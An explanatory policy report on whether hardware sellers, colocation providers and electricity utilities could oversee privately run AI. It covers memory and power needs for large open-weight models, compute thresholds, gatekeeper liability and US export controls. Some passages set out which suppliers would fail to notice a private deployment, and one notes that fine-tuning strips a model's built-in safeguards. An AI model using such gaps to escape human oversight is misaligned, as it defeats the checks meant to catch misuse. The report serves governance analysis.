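# Hardware sellers, electricity suppliers and colocation providers as overseers of privately run AI

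## What changes when AI runs on hardware its user owns?

Most people who use AI models reach them over the internet. Their requests go to data-centre servers run by the model's developer or a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing on servers it owns). In a private deployment, the user runs the model on hardware they own or control, at home, on business premises or in rented data-centre space. People have ordinary reasons for wanting this, such as keeping client files in the building or not depending on somebody else's prices and terms. But it also means that the developer and cloud provider, the companies best placed to notice misuse, no longer handle the requests.

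Even when a user owns the hardware, other firms designed the chips, built and sold the server, and supply the electricity. Governments already enforce some rules through such firms, most visibly export controls on advanced chips, and researchers have proposed going further. How far these firms could identify, monitor, report or refuse a private operator depends on what they can observe and what the law lets them do. Both differ greatly between a chip designer and an electricity utility.

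### Training, inference and open weights

Today's AI models consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), this stage is the most computing-intensive part of building a model. Later refinement, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples, typically takes much less computing. Inference means using the finished model to compute an output from a user's input. A chatbot does this by predicting one piece of text after another.

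One training run needs far more computing than one answer. But a popular service gives so many answers that inference accounts for most AI computing overall; Sastry and colleagues cite Amazon Web Services' estimate of 90% for its own workload. A single user needs only a tiny fraction of the total, and engineers can often compress a large model until it runs on hardware that could never have trained it.

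An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights is almost irreversible, because the file is easy to copy and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Weights that a developer meant to keep secret can also leak through hacking or a dishonest employee. Once the file is on the user's own machine, the model can run without any further contact with the company that made it.

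### One request, three machines

A user's request that a model look for exploitable flaws in a piece of network software could be innocent or malicious, since security teams and intruders both routinely look for such flaws.

When a user sends a request to the developer's own service, it arrives with an account attached. The developer's computers have to process the text to answer it, so the developer can log it, run automated checks on it and compare it with the account's earlier requests. If the pattern looks bad, the developer can close the account, though a determined user may come back under another name. Investigators can also use the logs afterwards.

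Now suppose the user rents accelerators (chips built or used for AI calculation) from a cloud provider and loads an open-weight model onto them. The developer can no longer ban the user's account, monitor usage or keep logs. The cloud provider can still shut off the user's account, and it holds a good deal of data about the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists names, card details and IP addresses, the hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours, and the power use and internal network traffic of the rented machines. But cloud providers typically design their services so that they cannot inspect a customer's code and data. The provider can therefore probably tell that a customer is running inference on a large scale, but not which model is answering or that the questions concern network flaws.

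On a private rack, that account disappears as well. The user is both customer and operator, and can keep or delete whatever logs exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as the most immediately available way to monitor AI computing, but says their main limitation is that they do not cover hardware on the user's own premises.

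The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests does travel with the weights, but this safeguard is weak when the owner controls the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty ways to govern AI at the inference stage, concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on an outside platform can persist. A model running on a private rack has no outside platform to apply such controls.

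When a user moves from the developer's service to a rented server, outsiders can no longer see what people ask the AI, though the cloud provider still has the user's name and credit card. When the user then moves to a private rack, outsiders also lose the record of who is computing how much and the ability to shut the system off.

### Who still supplies the private operator

Five kinds of firm may help supply or house a privately owned rack of AI servers. A chip designer such as Nvidia specifies the accelerator and provides the low-level software that runs it. A server maker combines accelerators with memory, processors and networking to make a working machine. A distributor or reseller sells the machine on, and may be the only firm in the chain that knows the buyer's name. If the buyer has no suitable room, a colocation provider rents them space, power, cooling and network links. An electricity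 utility supplies the premises, but if these belong to a colocation provider, the utility may have no dealings with the AI operator.

Few operators need all five. A hobbyist with a gaming card needs only a shop and a household electricity contract, and somebody who buys a used server from its previous owner may never deal with the designer, the maker or the distributor. Sellers deal with customers around the time of purchase and perhaps again for repairs, whereas colocation providers and utilities serve them continuously and bill them every month.

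### The case for governing AI through hardware

Sastry and colleagues give a reason to look to these firms for oversight. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people), because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms make it. But they were mainly considering large facilities, and each of these properties applies differently to a single customer's rack.

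Large AI clusters are hard to hide because of their size. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a cluster also needs an industrial building, permits and an allocation of power. But they concede that a single copy of a model needs so little computing that finding the machine it runs on is extremely difficult.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. A regulator can therefore tell a cloud provider to cut off a customer. When customers hold the chips themselves, no cloud provider can cut them off, so a seller has to refuse before delivery or a supplier has to withhold something the machine still needs, such as power.

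Computing hardware is also easy to measure. Anyone with the sales records can count the chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each. They can then work out how much a buyer could compute, but not what the buyer actually computes or for whom.

A few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, according to the 2021 and 2023 sources that Sastry and colleagues used. But a private buyer deals with a server maker or a reseller, and there are many more of those.

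Sastry and colleagues, who make a leading case for hardware governance, also recommend excluding small-scale computing from it, partly to protect privacy, and consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every deployment of a model. Their advice therefore weighs against having chip sellers or utilities oversee modest private deployments. Part of this advice is dated, because in early 2024 they did not expect devices outside data centres to be suited to running the most powerful models. By September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* listed compression onto consumer hardware among the main ways capability is moving out of regulators' reach. The privacy objection still applies even if small machines can do more than expected.

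### What the legal thresholds count

Lawmakers have already tied legal duties to computing power, but only to the amount used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are individual additions or multiplications (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

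Ansari compared this threshold with the 10²⁶ operations in US Executive Order 14110 and with the looser, non-statutory British approach, and found no obligation tied to inference in any of them. The American order, which a later order revoked in January 2025, had one provision that came closer to covering private hardware. It required companies that acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whatever they meant to use it for. However, the requirement applied only to clusters of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 accelerators running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

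The EU's AI Act allows some flexibility around its computing threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk by decision, under a paragraph of Article 51 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists a model's reach in the internal market, alongside its capabilities, as a possible source of systemic risk. The Commission must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make them out of date. These provisions all concern how a model is classified. A company that downloads a model and runs it continuously, on any number of racks, does not cross a computing threshold by doing so. The company may have other duties, since the Act separately regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, but the quantity of inference triggers none of them.

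The omission matters more as inference becomes a source of capability. A model can sample many answers and keep the best, or reason longer before replying. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference at inference. The second model falls below the European threshold, and its owner supplies the missing computation later, on hardware that no threshold covers.

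### Four roles, and why a supplier sees less

The most developed proposal for overseeing AI through an intermediary concerns cloud providers. Heim and colleagues want them to stand between AI companies and regulators, roughly as banks do under money-laundering rules, and they divide the job into four roles:

- A securer protects models and data from theft, with guards and locks as well as firewalls.
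- A record-keeper stores information on who used how much computing, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a customer.
- A verifier checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their workloads match what they declared.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

Reporting to the authorities is a separate duty. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases a provider should keep its records to itself until a legal power, such as a warrant, requires it to release them. They rate keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible with current tools, and checking identities and detecting large-scale training or inference as likely feasible. A provider cannot establish which model a customer runs, or on what data, without looking at the customer's code or data.

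Their proposal covers very large owners that use their computing in-house, so that a technology giant could not avoid oversight by calling its use internal. It deliberately excludes smaller firms and individuals. A cloud provider holds all four roles over the same machine, but no single supplier of an ordinary private rack does. A colocation provider can lock the doors, a distributor can keep a sales record and check a buyer's identity, and a utility can cut the power.

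Information is likewise split among the suppliers. The middle column below lists what cloud providers collect, based on Heim and colleagues' inventory, and the right-hand column shows what each supplier could ordinarily learn from its position.

| Information | Cloud provider | Suppliers of a private deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Names, payment details, IP addresses | Each firm knows its own direct customer, who may be a reseller or a landlord |
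| Hardware and hours of use | Both, for billing | Sellers know the hardware but not the hours |
| Power and traffic of the whole cluster | Both, for maintenance | Colocation provider and utility can meter power; traffic between the owner's machines stays in the rack |
| Activity inside each machine | Some providers collect it | Nothing, unless the chip itself reports it |
| Code, data and prompts | Normally nothing | Nothing |

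A small calculation shows how much the second row matters. If a customer has *N* accelerators, each capable of *r* operations per second, and uses them for *t* seconds, it can perform at most *N* × *r* × *t* operations. A cloud provider knows all three numbers from its invoices, and Heim and colleagues judge that this billing data would be very hard or impossible for customers to falsify. A server seller knows *N* and *r* on the day of sale but not *t*, nor whether the buyer still owns the machine. A utility knows how much energy a building used and over what period, but would have to guess what hardware was inside. Eight accelerators running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each can perform about 2 × 10²² operations in a 30-day month, so they would need about forty years at full speed to reach the figure in the AI Act, even if the Act counted inference.

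Cloud providers can misidentify workloads even with their fuller data. In research reviewed by Heim and colleagues, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to commercial use, because the researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. The jobs also didn't come from customers with a reason to disguise them. A supplier without access to the machine would have poorer data and face the same difficulty.

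### When should a supplier answer for its customer?

Whether the law should hold a firm liable for failing to act against a customer is a separate question from whether the firm could act, and it is much older than AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. He treated it as part of a wider problem that includes the responsibility of accountants and lawyers for their clients' frauds. He stressed that such liability usually supplements penalties on the wrongdoer and raises the same issues of practicality and cost as any other means of enforcement. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, calls his article the most influential work on the subject. She explains that the approach is attractive because a third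 party that usually gains nothing from the misconduct may have information, resources or authority that the state lacks.

For a firm that sells chips, floor space or power, this reasoning implies four conditions.

1. There is identifiable misconduct, and penalties on the wrongdoer alone do not deter enough of it.
2. The wrongdoer needs what the supplier provides and cannot easily get it elsewhere.
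3. The supplier can tell misconduct from ordinary custom at a reasonable cost.
4. Liability for the supplier, added to direct penalties, deters more cheaply than the alternatives would.

The first condition is easy to overlook. Running an open-weight model on one's own server crosses none of the computing thresholds described above, so a supplier told to watch for "private AI" would have no offence to look for. The supplier would need a narrower rule, such as a ban on selling certain chips to certain buyers, or a crime that the operator commits with the model's help. The second condition favours the makers of new accelerators, because there are few of them, but is of little help with chips already in circulation. AI hardware needs electricity, but so do the lights and lifts in the same building.

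Most proposals to enlist suppliers will struggle with the third condition. An accountant can read a client's books, but a distributor sees only an order form and a utility sees only a meter reading. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) addresses the fourth condition in the context of corporate wrongdoing. It finds gatekeeper liability "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers wary of new liability, because someone must show that it improves on holding the individuals and the company directly responsible. Nobody has yet shown this for the suppliers of private AI.

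Laidlaw adds an objection that calculations of deterrence don't capture. Traditional gatekeeper theory treats the people subject to gatekeepers only as possible wrongdoers, but they also have rights, including privacy. A private firm that takes over part of the state's work is not subject to the public service norms that would bind an official doing the same job. If a chip seller wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can try another seller, but someone whom the local electricity utility wrongly cuts off may have no other supplier.

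## How much hardware and electricity does a private deployment need?

A private deployment can range from a gaming computer to a rack that uses as much electricity as a small factory. The machine a user needs depends largely on memory, because the accelerators have to hold the whole model while it runs.

One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open model by parameter count. It is also close to the best commercial models on some tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical computer tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

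### Working out the memory

The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB) at four bits each, and would take up 5,600 GB at 16 bits, a common format for uncompressed models.

The real file is somewhat larger. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, whose download is 1,561 GB according to Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1,490 GB in total. The remainder is presumably parts of the model stored at higher precision. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, so it should need about the same memory if Moonshot kept the format.

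The model uses only a small part of its network for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the network contains 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses 16 of them per token. About 104 billion parameters are active, less than 4% of the total. This greatly reduces calculation but saves no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

The machine also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, so that it does not have to reread the text from the start for each new token. In most models this store grows steadily with the length of the conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used open-source program for running models, explains that most of K3's layers instead keep a store of fixed size, which makes conversations of up to a million tokens practical. Even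 so, running twenty long conversations at once takes far more memory than running one.

### Which machines can hold it

Eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators have 2,304 GB of memory in total. By Spheron's figures, K3 leaves 743 GB of that free for conversations, but the vLLM developers write that the model "can barely fit" in such a server. Eight of the slightly older B200s are about 25 GB short of the memory needed for the weights alone, so the vLLM developers give 16 as the minimum for that generation. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide likewise uses 16 GB200s for one copy of the model, or 32 of the older H200s.

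Serving a whole company takes more hardware than loading the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3* setup guide lists a minimum of eight GB300s (the B300's counterpart in Nvidia's rack systems) and recommends several machines for production traffic. Northflank, a cloud platform, reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators, which is roughly a full rack of 72. A single server is therefore the smallest sensible purchase.

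No desktop machine has close to enough memory for K3.1 Pro. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter on running AI at home, describes 128 GB as the ceiling for a single consumer machine and predicts that this will hold at least through the end of 2026. Fitting K3.1 Pro into 128 GB would require storing each parameter in less than 0.4 bits. Some enthusiasts link several computers, but most desktop users choose a smaller model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. At four bits per parameter, it needs 60 GB plus working memory, which fits within the 128 GB limit. A gaming card with 32 GB can hold a model of about 32 billion parameters in the same format.

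### Price, power and users

The table's power figures for the three sizes are approximate maximums from manufacturers' specifications, with an allowance for the rest of the gaming computer. The yearly totals assume the machine runs at that level day and night. Real consumption would usually be lower, though a building's cooling would add to it. Nvidia publishes no list price for the two larger systems, so their prices are rough market figures.

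| | Desktop machine | Server with eight B300s | Rack with 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the model | 32 GB (gaming card) or 128 GB (small workstation) | 2,304 GB | About 20,700 GB |
| What it can run | A model of 32 or 120 billion parameters | One copy of K3.1 Pro | Several copies of K3.1 Pro |
| Price | About $4,000 | About $500,000 | $3 million to $4 million |
| Maximum draw | 0.24 kW (workstation) to 0.8 kW (gaming computer) | 14 kW | 140 kW |
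| Electricity per year | 2,100 to 7,000 kWh | 123,000 kWh | 1.2 million kWh |
| Agents served at once | One or two | About 30 | 300 to 600 |

The last row is the least certain. The rack estimate is based on tests in vLLM's guide, in which simulated coding agents shared a group of GB300s. One arrangement served 240 agents on 56 accelerators and another served 336 on 40, or 4.3 and 8.4 agents per accelerator. At those rates, a rack of 72 accelerators would serve roughly 300 to 600 agents. The guide's tests on 16 GB200s went up to 56 agents, or 3.5 per accelerator, which suggests 28 for a server with eight. The server estimate is an extrapolation, since a single B300 server has a different amount of spare memory per chip.

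People use less computing capacity than agents because they stop to read and think. If one employee in ten has a request running at any moment, the server could support nearly 300 staff and the rack several thousand.

On a desktop, the speed at which the chip can read its memory limits how fast a model generates text. Nemotron's active parameters occupy about 6 GB at four bits, and the machine has to read them all for each token. A small workstation that reads 273 GB per second, the figure Nvidia gives for its DGX Spark, can therefore produce at most about 45 tokens per second for one user. This is faster than most people read, but slow for a team of agents.

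An average American household uses about 10,500 kWh of electricity a year. A gaming computer running at full power would use two-thirds of that if it ran all year without stopping, and less than a quarter if it ran eight hours a day. The server uses as much as 12 households. American commercial customers, such as shops and offices, average around 70,000 kWh, so the server uses somewhat less than two of them combined. Industrial customers average about a million kWh, slightly less than the rack uses. Individual customers vary widely. A supermarket can easily use more than the rack because of its refrigerators, and a steelworks uses vastly more.

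### How far behind is a desktop model?

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025, about level with the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

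That measurement is now sixteen months old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which lists findings up to the end of October 2026, has no newer one for consumer hardware. The more recent figures cover open models of any size, including those that need a server. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index of general capability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to a finding published in October.

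So a desktop model is probably more than four months behind the frontier, and perhaps about a year. That lag may not reassure a regulator much. Epoch also reported in October that GLM 5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A capability that worries people in a commercial model becomes available to private operators some months later, first to those with a server and then to those with a desktop.

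Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, helps to close the gap between the two by making a model smaller, though somewhat less accurate. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a compressed version of an earlier Kimi model, uses four bits instead of 16 and needs about 75% less memory. Epoch's comparison also depends on quantisation in practice, because a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, twice what the gaming card can hold, and 16 GB at four.

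Converting a finished model to four bits usually lowers its scores on standard tests only slightly, while going below about three bits tends to do much more damage. With K3, Moonshot instead applied the four-bit rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it. The four-bit version is the original, so private users who run it are not giving up a better full-size copy.

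QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the model further, reducing the experts to 2.5 bits per parameter. It fits on one server with eight H200s, where Nvidia's guide uses 32. The compressed copy may not answer as well as the original, and small errors have more chances to matter in long chains of reasoning. But if the loss is tolerable for the job, a buyer can use a quarter as many chips from an older generation. This weakens any rule that assumes a large model needs the newest hardware.

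### How much inference is private, and why?

Nobody seems to have a good count of the tokens processed on private servers, because the owners don't report them to anyone. Companies that host models for others do count tokens, because they charge for them. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the hosting company Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. People's Daily puts China's total above 500 trillion.

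Download counts are a poor measure of local use. People's Daily cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, but an automated system may fetch the same file many times, and many people who download a model run it on a rented server. The figures are more useful for showing which sizes are popular. Among models whose size was listed, theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, found that those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all recorded downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. Most local use therefore probably involves small models that run on an ordinary computer, including many that only sort text or search documents. Deployments on the scale of K3.1 Pro must be a very small share.

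People's Daily calls local deployment crucial for users with strict data privacy requirements. Owners also decide when to change the model and can train it further on private data. The display maker BOE, for example, built its own model from Chinese open models and production-line data, and uses it across its factories to find and repair defects. People's Daily does not mention where that model runs, so the example is better evidence for the appeal of open weights than for that of private hosting.

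Cost is a weaker reason to buy a server rather than rent one than it first appears. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per accelerator per hour, so renting a server with eight accelerators costs between $158,000 and $210,000 a year. A server bought for $500,000 that uses about $17,000 of electricity a year, at 14 cents per kWh, would pay for itself in roughly two and a half to three and a half years, not counting staff, cooling and repairs. This assumes the buyer would otherwise rent the whole server around the clock.

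Few private owners could keep it that busy. In the same benchmark, each B300 handled 6,083 tokens per second, mostly for agents that reread long texts. Eight of them would handle 4.2 billion tokens a day at that pace, and SemiAnalysis calculates that each million would cost about ten cents. A company that uses a tenth of the capacity pays about ten times as much per token, and would usually do better to share a machine with a host's other customers. Private servers therefore make most sense for organisations that have steady, heavy use or reasons other than price.

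### Which suppliers would notice?

Suppliers have little reason to scrutinize AI that runs on a desktop machine. A retailer sells the same cards and workstations to gamers, video editors and engineers, and may sell them for cash. No colocation provider is involved, and the machine adds less to the electricity the utility supplies than an electric heater would.

The eight-accelerator server is conspicuous when somebody buys it new, because it costs as much as a house, has few uses besides AI, and the seller will normally arrange delivery and support. Dell already lists its XE9780 server as compatible with Kimi K3, so a server maker can know which models its product could run, though not which one the buyer will load. A colocation provider would notice too, since the customer has to order 14 kW of power, more than many ordinary racks can supply. Whether the utility would notice depends on the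 building. The server would multiply a household's bill by about thirteen, but in a factory the increase could fall within the bill's normal variation.

Nearly everyone in the chain would notice the installation of a full rack. A limited number of companies build such systems, and each rack needs liquid cooling and a floor that can bear well over a tonne. Few offices could house one, so the buyer would probably turn to a colocation provider or ask the utility for a larger connection. But the utility would find a 140 kW request unremarkable, since a new supermarket might ask for the same. Matching the 25-megawatt cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example would take about 180 of these racks.

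## What do export controls require of chip and server sellers, and do they work?

US export controls already give sellers of chips and servers a detailed legal duty to find out who some of their customers are. The controls forbid sending certain hardware to certain countries, companies or uses without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls and has applied them to AI chips since 2022. The results are the best evidence available on how well a seller can police its buyers.

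The controls apply to exports, so an American company that buys a server from an American dealer and runs it in Ohio needs no licence, however it uses the machine. A private operator abroad may need one for the same purchase.

### How a chip comes to need a licence

The exporter starts by finding the item's classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. Number 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a server maker cannot avoid the control by selling the chip inside a machine. The main test is the chip's total processing performance (TPP):

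TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The strictest class, 3A090.a, begins at 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Even the RTX 5090, the gaming card in Epoch AI's comparison, has a TPP of about 6,700.

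Next the exporter checks whether the destination country, the buyer's parent company or the intended use makes a licence necessary. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. The US also claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it makes little difference that TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

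Rules about a buyer's intended use depend on what the seller knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS publishes a list of red flags that should make a seller stop and ask questions. For example, a trading company founded two months ago might order fifty AI servers, decline installation and support, and give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. All of this matches the list, and a seller who ships anyway will struggle to claim they didn't know.

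A more careful buyer presents a real office, a plausible business plan and a signed promise not to resell. The seller can ask for more documents but has no power to search the premises or demand bank records. BIS can send officials to inspect the buyer before it grants a licence, or to check after delivery that the machines are at the location stated in the paperwork, but many sales never get such a visit.

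### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than its restricted chips but did AI calculations about as fast, and sold them legally in China for a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test and adding the test of performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory. Private users lost less than the drop in calculation speed suggests, because memory speed often limits inference more than calculation speed does.

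Licensing also depends on who owns the buyer. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5), which includes China, wherever the company itself is located. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling sellers to keep applying for these licences, apparently because some thought the requirement had lapsed. It added that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises sellers to establish who owns the buyer, and where that owner has its headquarters, before shipping.

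The most ambitious version of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never came into use. Issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Close allies would have had largely free access, and most other countries would have had quotas. In most of the world, each buyer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The framework also created the first export control on model weights, but it covered only certain advanced closed models, so anybody could still have downloaded an open-weight model.

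The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Meanwhile, it loosened some controls. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Shipments to China and Macau may total at most half the volume American customers receive, and the buyer must screen remote users. In July, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips.

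A seller therefore has to keep up with rules that change several times a year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening. Nvidia can employ a department for this, but a small reseller may have only one person, who also has other work.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing over a network fell outside its export regulations. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and sell computing time on them to a customer in Shanghai.

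The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It adds 15 CFR 744.24, which requires a licence for the hardware rather than for the rental contract. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers computing provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based there, and the data centre can be anywhere. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

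Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with data centres in two cities may therefore have to add their TPP together.

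The rule also covers what happens after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase. The restriction can therefore apply to someone who buys a used machine abroad. Building the chip into a foreign product does not avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

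Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A second part of the rule extends the licence requirement to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of chips being passed on from there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

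The table shows how the rules now treat several ordinary buyers of Nvidia's GB300 racks, assuming that no buyer is on a blacklist and the seller has no reason to suspect resale.

| Buyer and use | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| American company, in the US | No, because there is no export |
| German company, in Germany for its own use | No |
| Chinese group's German subsidiary, in Germany for its own use | Yes, because of the parent company |
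| Malaysian company, in Malaysia for its own use | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| American company, in Malaysia for its own use | No, if the required reports go in |
| German data centre supplying over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |

In the first four rows, the buyer could run the same model for the same purpose. What changes the answer is nationality and location.

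### What 12 million TPP looks like

These figures express the threshold as a number of chips. They use Nvidia's published peak speeds without the "sparsity" shortcut, which skips some calculations and doubles the advertised speed of many chips.

| Accelerator | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
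| GB200 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Four racks of 72 GB200s each have a combined score of 11.5 million, just under the threshold, and adding a fifth rack exceeds it. Three racks of GB300s are enough to exceed it, and they would cost $9 million to $12 million and draw about 420 kilowatts. The older H100s would need nearly a megawatt to reach the same score, based on Sastry and colleagues' power figure.

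Part of this difference is an artefact of the formula. The GB300 scores high because it is fast at 4-bit arithmetic. That speed is very useful for inference on a compressed model but less so for training, which usually needs more bits. At eight bits the GB300 scores only 40,000, the same as the GB200. The formula therefore rates the GB300 as 50% more powerful than the GB200 even for a customer who gains nothing from 4-bit arithmetic.

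Twelve million TPP is a modest amount for training but a large one for inference. It equals about 758 H100s, which would take about 77 days at their 8-bit peak to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and perhaps half a year at the efficiency of real training runs. Three GB300 racks, which have roughly the same TPP, could serve about 900 to 1,800 agents at once, based on the estimates for a single rack. An eight-accelerator B300 server, which can hold a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 4% of the 12 million TPP.

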